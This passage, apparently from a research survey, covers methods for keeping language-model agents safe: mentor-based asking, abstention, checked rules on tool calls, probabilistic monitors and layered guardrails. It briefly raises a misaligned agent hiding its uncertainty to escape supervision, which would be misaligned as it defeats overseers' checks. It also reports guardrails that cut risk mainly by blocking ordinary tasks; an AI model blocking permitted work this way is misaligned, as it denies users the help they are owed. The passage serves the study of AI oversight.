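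- **From little added risk to high reward.** The same algorithm needs no changes. If its total added risk is at most R, its expected reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)·R below the mentor's.

The third stage works because the agent never observes the risk, so the bound R holds simultaneously for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof applies the bound to risk functions that describe where actions lead, which shows that, at each step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent therefore loses at most R per step from being in worse states, plus at most R in total from its own choices. Over 10,000 steps with R = 0.02, it loses at most about 200 out of a possible 10,000.

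Unlike SafeMDP, this agent relies on the mentor to avoid traps, so it doesn't need to know where actions lead or to certify a way back. Local generalisation must now also apply to the consequences of actions, which means that copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states.

### Is there a usable distance for language agents?

The theorem covers any encoding of situations that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which usually carry similar cancer risks. They argue that if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart.

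Such an encoding always exists in theory. With two actions, it could assign each situation a 0 or a 1 according to the mentor's choice, and local generalisation would hold with n = 1 and L = 1. But computing that number requires already knowing the mentor's choice. In practice, an agent needs to measure unfamiliarity without that knowledge, and the common text embeddings discussed earlier often place an instruction close to its reversal.

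The number of possible actions also matters. The basic bounds are for two actions, and the standard extension runs a separate learner for each further action. An agent can write too many strings for each to have its own learner. The agent could instead draft one tool call and decide only whether to run it. The draft then becomes part of the situation, so the distance again has to separate the two DELETE commands.

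*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes a test of detectors for unfamiliar inputs in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Established detectors were no better than chance at deciding when to hand control to an expert. A simple check of how strongly the agent favoured one action did better, but had only moderate success. The game provides only indirect evidence about text, but a moved coin resembles a missing WHERE clause because both are small changes in the input that matter a great deal for the task.

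Language models have some information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was correct, although chat models' probabilities did not match their actual accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most research on measuring uncertainty still covers single questions, not long tasks. An agent also needs to know when to ask. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an agent can recognise uncertainty and still ask when it already has enough information to act.

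### Who could be the mentor?

The proof requires a mentor who answers immediately and follows one fixed policy. Members of a team may answer the same question differently, and one person's answers can change over time. Help can also arrive late. Plaut recommends that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback while it waits, but stopping halfway through a task can do damage. The agent also has to ask early enough, because an early irreversible action can limit all later corrections (*Designing for Doubt*, 2026).

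An agent would get faster answers by asking a stronger language model, and *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) lists this kind of deferral among the current uses of uncertainty estimates. However, Plaut warns that a supervising AI system can also fail in unfamiliar situations. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, so even a small risk in each of the mentor's actions would add up over a long run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if no reliable mentor exists.

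A machine mentor's policy is learnable in theory. Neural networks with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16 billion) policies, so with two actions their Littlestone dimension is at most 16 billion. But the bound on added risk is multiplied by that dimension, and the algorithm would have to track an enormous set of candidate policies. According to the 2025 paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires so much computation and partly because it needs perfect distances.

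Another objection is that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut agrees that this is likely and presents asking for help as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to detect a misaligned one. In the theorem, a fixed distance check decides when to ask, so software separate from the agent could enforce the check if a reliable distance measure existed.

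### How many questions could people answer?

Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. Suppose one person supervises 100 agents that each make 1,000 tool calls a day, and can answer one question a minute for eight hours, or 480 a day. The agents can then ask for help with 0.48% of their calls.

If n = 1 and all omitted factors are set to one, the 2025 bound falls to that share after 1.9 billion calls. The 100 agents would need about 50 years to make that many calls, even if they shared every answer. For n = 10, they would need about 10⁵¹ calls.

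These are worst-case figures for an agent that starts with no knowledge, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set could improve the bounds considerably, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space. For a language agent, this data set could be records of past tool calls with known outcomes. Similar tasks may also occupy only a small part of the space, but nobody has shown how small that part is for text.

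### Stopping instead of asking

If no mentor is available, an agent can still decline to act. Plaut and colleagues tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Telling the models to quit if they could not rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A language model assigned the scores, and the experiment did not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of simply mentioning safety.

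Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a related setting in which an agent can follow an existing policy or abstain, and abstaining always gives a reward of zero. The agent abstains in situations far from a known familiar point. Nearer that point, it acts until the evidence shows that acting is harmful in that part of the space. They prove that the agent's average regret per round approaches zero if situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and rewards have a known Lipschitz constant.

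This agent learns from bad outcomes, so it doesn't avoid every harmful trial. Over a million rounds, it explores up to a distance of about 14 from the familiar point. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a single action there could lose almost 14 and gain at most 1. The dimension n again dominates the bound, which grows like T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1). For n = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 10¹⁸, far more than the agent could lose.

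*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) does not use distances. Its agent learns to imitate an expert from recorded actions in one environment and unlabelled recordings of the same expert in a new one. The agent considers every policy that agrees with the recorded actions, follows one of these policies, and uses a small group of the others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the policy it is following.

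A symmetry argument shows why a small group is enough. If the expert's policy and K validators were all drawn at random from the same set, the expert would be the first to disagree with the acting policy in at most one of K + 1 cases. The proof extends this bound to any expert in the set through a careful choice of the validators' distribution. With 99 validators, the agent would on average continue past the expert's first disagreement in at most 1% of the recorded runs. ActSafe had no such guarantee for the disagreement between its neural networks.

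The number of recordings needed does not depend on the dimension of the situations or, if the total loss in a run is bounded, on the length of the task. For policies without randomness, it grows like ln(number of policies)/ε², where ε is the tolerated extra loss. This is manageable for a small set of policies, but networks with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 10¹² recorded runs at ε = 0.1, with constants set to one. The theorem also covers only the harm done before the agent stops.

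## Can rules on tool calls supply the guarantee instead?

The methods so far require an agent to learn which actions are harmful from trials, past records or a mentor, but sometimes people already know. A shop, for example, knows that a refund must not exceed the price the customer paid, so it can have ordinary software check every refund against that limit before it goes through. The language model can still write any text, because only its tool calls change the shop's records.

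### Five tools instead of every string

Suppose a shop with 10,000 open orders gives its agent five tools. Each tool accepts a fixed list of arguments, and each argument's type limits its values.

| Tool | Arguments | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | order | 10,000 |
| Cancel | order | 10,000 |
| Refund | order; amount from 1 to 10,000 cents | 100 million |
| Change address | order; one of five saved addresses | 50,000 |
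| Send notice | order; one of 20 templates | 200,000 |

That makes about 100 million possible calls, compared with 10⁵³⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Nobody has to certify the calls one by one. A single comparison checks that any refund is no more than the price paid minus earlier refunds on the same order. The cancel tool takes exactly one order number, so a missing clause can't turn one cancellation into thousands.

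The saving depends on the types of argument the tools accept. If the notice tool accepted free text, the number of possible calls would become very large again, and a rule such as "include no private information" would depend on what the text means. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that inspecting outputs cannot exactly enforce a requirement defined by meaning or effect. Templates avoid the problem because the model doesn't choose the words.

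Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* which policies can be enforced exactly by a check before each tool call. Exact enforcement means blocking every violation without interfering with any compliant run. For this to be possible, every violation must happen at a definite call, and the software must be able to recognise that call from the history so far. A daily cap on transfers meets these conditions, but "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because a missing confirmation might still arrive later. The theorem also assumes that the facts the rules use are correct. If a fallible judge supplies those facts, the guarantee becomes statistical.

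### From hazards to rules

Someone still has to decide which rules to write. In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in a five-page paper that reports no empirical study. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which aviation engineers use to find hazards in how the parts of a system interact.

Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change them and send emails. When the user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting but reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The harm comes from private data flowing from one tool to the other, although neither reading the calendar nor sending an email is harmful in itself.

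The procedure has five steps:

1. List the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, and the other participants value timely notice.
2. Turn each value into a possible loss, and look for agent behaviour that could cause it.
3. Write precise rules against that behaviour. Here, no email may contain data private from its recipient, and an email to every participant must directly follow each calendar change.
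4. Label the data and the tools. Labels record whether data is confidential, whether a tool's output is trustworthy, and whether the tool can read, write or execute. Information derived from private data inherits a label at least as strict.
5. Have software outside the agent intercept each call. Depending on the rules, it blocks the call, allows it, asks the user to confirm it or requires another call to follow.

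Tool providers would supply the labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

Step 4 can make the rules very conservative. Once the model has read the calendar, anything it writes might depend on a private entry, so the most cautious rule blocks all emails from then on. Doshi and colleagues suggest milder options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model or allowing approved templates. For the rule about notifying participants, software can block every other call until the emails go out, but this doesn't make the agent send them.

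The team checked the idea in Alloy, a program that searches all possible runs of a simplified model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a leak. With them, it found no violations, and useful runs remained possible. This supports the logic of the rules within a small model. The team left the software to enforce them on real tools for future work.

### How much the rules cover

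Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the requirements in three benchmarks, for customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. They judged that software rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The rest involved things like tone, invented facts and common sense. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so they may not reflect what a hospital would ask for.

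These benchmarks are unusual, because 85% of the 80 agent-safety benchmarks that the team reviewed stated no requirement precise enough to verify. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks. Rules are much harder to write for an agent that can run any command on a computer than for one with five shop tools.

Rules don't have to make an agent less useful. They raised the first-attempt success of an in-car assistant based on GPT-5 from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

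In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) add a proof that every call the checking software approves satisfies the written policy. They wrote 45 rules for 43 tools in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. In customer-service tests, five models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. The guarded agents received an explanation whenever the software blocked a call, and they completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guard. That difference was not statistically significant.

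A second test shows how much the choice of policy matters. Under a policy that authorised no sensitive changes to data, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them needed such changes.

Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee holds if the software that reads the shop's or airline's records reports them accurately and every consequential call passes through the check. The guarantee covers only the rules that people wrote and reviewed, and it excludes harm done by the agent's replies to the user. In the customer-service tests, a language model acting as judge still flagged 6.5% of the guarded runs for breaking the original policy, although every call in them had passed the check. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements missing from the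 rules.

### Estimating the chance of trouble ahead

A rule that blocks a forbidden step may act too late. If a household robot must not leave a stove unattended for more than ten minutes, a warning at the tenth minute is little use. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, designed to warn earlier.

The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination leads to each other combination in recorded runs. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps, or about 17%. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes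 if that probability falls below a threshold.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one, provided there are enough recordings and the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. The second condition is hard to meet for a language agent, because its next step can depend on anything earlier in the conversation.

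For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks required between 530 and about 100,000 recordings. The experiments used 30 per task, so the theorem does not certify their results. An error of ε = 0.1 is also large, because a calculated safety of 90% could mean a true safety of 80%. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take roughly 100 times as many recordings. Dimension is also a problem again, in a different form, because the number of possible states doubles with each added fact, so 20 facts allow about a million states.

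Stricter intervention made the household agent safer but sharply reduced the share of tasks it completed. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Warnings at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and completion to 10.4%.

Interventions also change the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict. Ray shows that recordings made without a guard may not reveal how an agent will act once a guard starts blocking it. The monitor learns its chain before deployment and does not update it afterwards.

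### Does safety require three layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argued in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) that no single guardrail can be enough. In an assume-guarantee design, each layer guarantees some property with a stated probability, provided its input meets an assumption. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

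Their example is a care robot that visits residents and brings them water. The first layer checks its plan against the user's intentions and the home's policies. The next checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The last controls speed and force while the robot moves. The probability that all three promises hold is

P(safe) = P(plan acceptable) × P(conditions acceptable, given the plan) × P(movement safe, given both)

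If each factor is 0.99, the result is about 0.97. The formula does not require the layers to fail independently.

The main step in Bensalem and colleagues' argument is that designers must check the plan before the robot observes the world, the conditions after it observes them, and the movement while it happens. A design with fewer than three separately certified stages must therefore either miss one of these checks or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages inside one component.

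This step checks the plan so early because some actions are irreversible, but that only justifies a check before the first irreversible action. Looking up an order does no harm, and whether a refund is permitted may depend on what the lookup returns. Sankar and colleagues' software checks permission and current conditions together, just before each call, so one stage can replace the first two.

Whether a last stage is needed also depends on the application. The proof assumes that something can still go wrong after the conditions pass the check, which is true of a moving robot. But if a database checks and executes a refund as one indivisible operation, there may be nothing to control between the check and the refund.

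The phrase about reconstruction protects the conclusion from counterexamples, because any single program that runs all the checks successfully counts as three hidden layers. Such a program could record each verdict separately and supply the data for the formula without three independent components. The argument does support the weaker recommendation of checking each property once the necessary information exists but before harm is possible.

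Estimating the formula's inputs is harder still, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, and several layers may rely on the same language model and fail together. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds a certification target, not a ready-to-use certificate.

### When predictions don't help

In another kind of guardrail, a language model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this idea in November 2026 in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Four models acted without predictions, with optional predictions, and with a compulsory check that could block actions. The table compares the first and last settings. The digital score, out of 100, measures how well the models kept to limits on tools, resources and information. The household figure is the share of runs confirmed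 as both successful and safe.

| Acting model | Digital tasks, no prediction | Digital tasks, compulsory check | Household tasks, no prediction | Household tasks, compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The compulsory check improved digital safety for all four models but improved household results for only one. It used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks and three times as many on household tasks. Optional predictions lowered the digital safety score for two of the four models.

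Part of the problem was the quality of the predictions. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that, because most steps were harmless, a model could miss many risky steps and still score well on overall accuracy. Several models also became much worse at spotting risks beyond the first step.

The team then altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, substituting irrelevant text for the real predictions raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Reversed predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7. A guardrail can therefore look effective because it obstructs the agent, much as SafeOpt avoids violations when it never leaves the safe seed. These results concern forecasts by language models, so they aren't evidence against rules that compare a call with recorded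 facts.

### A written limit or a learned one

Safe exploration and rules on tool calls need different knowledge from the people who use them.

| | Safe exploration | Rules on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limit comes from | measurements of an unknown safety function | people who write it down |
| What people must supply | a safe seed and a valid measure of regularity | a list of hazards, correct rules and accurate records |
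| What the guarantee covers | every trial in the run, with probability 1 − δ | every call through the checked interface, for the listed hazards |
| Harm that nobody listed | covered if the safety signal measures it | not covered |

Rules on tool calls don't require a kernel, norm bound or Lipschitz constant. If their conditions hold, they also prevent every forbidden call, whereas policy control sets limits only on average, so a small chance of a forbidden call can add up over a long task. But the proof doesn't show whether a rule is missing.

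Finding the missing rules gets harder as the number of tools grows, because people have to work out which combinations of tools are dangerous. Five tools form 20 ordered pairs in which data could flow from the first tool to the second, while 43 tools form 1,806 ordered pairs and 74,046 ordered triples. Software can check a call quickly however many combinations exist.

The two approaches could work together when people know what kind of rule they need but not the best number to put in it. A shop might know that it needs a cap on automatic refunds without knowing how high the cap can safely be. If losses change smoothly with the cap, an algorithm like SafeOpt could raise the cap from a known safe value. The algorithm would explore only one number, and its regularity assumption would apply to the cap instead of the agent's text.
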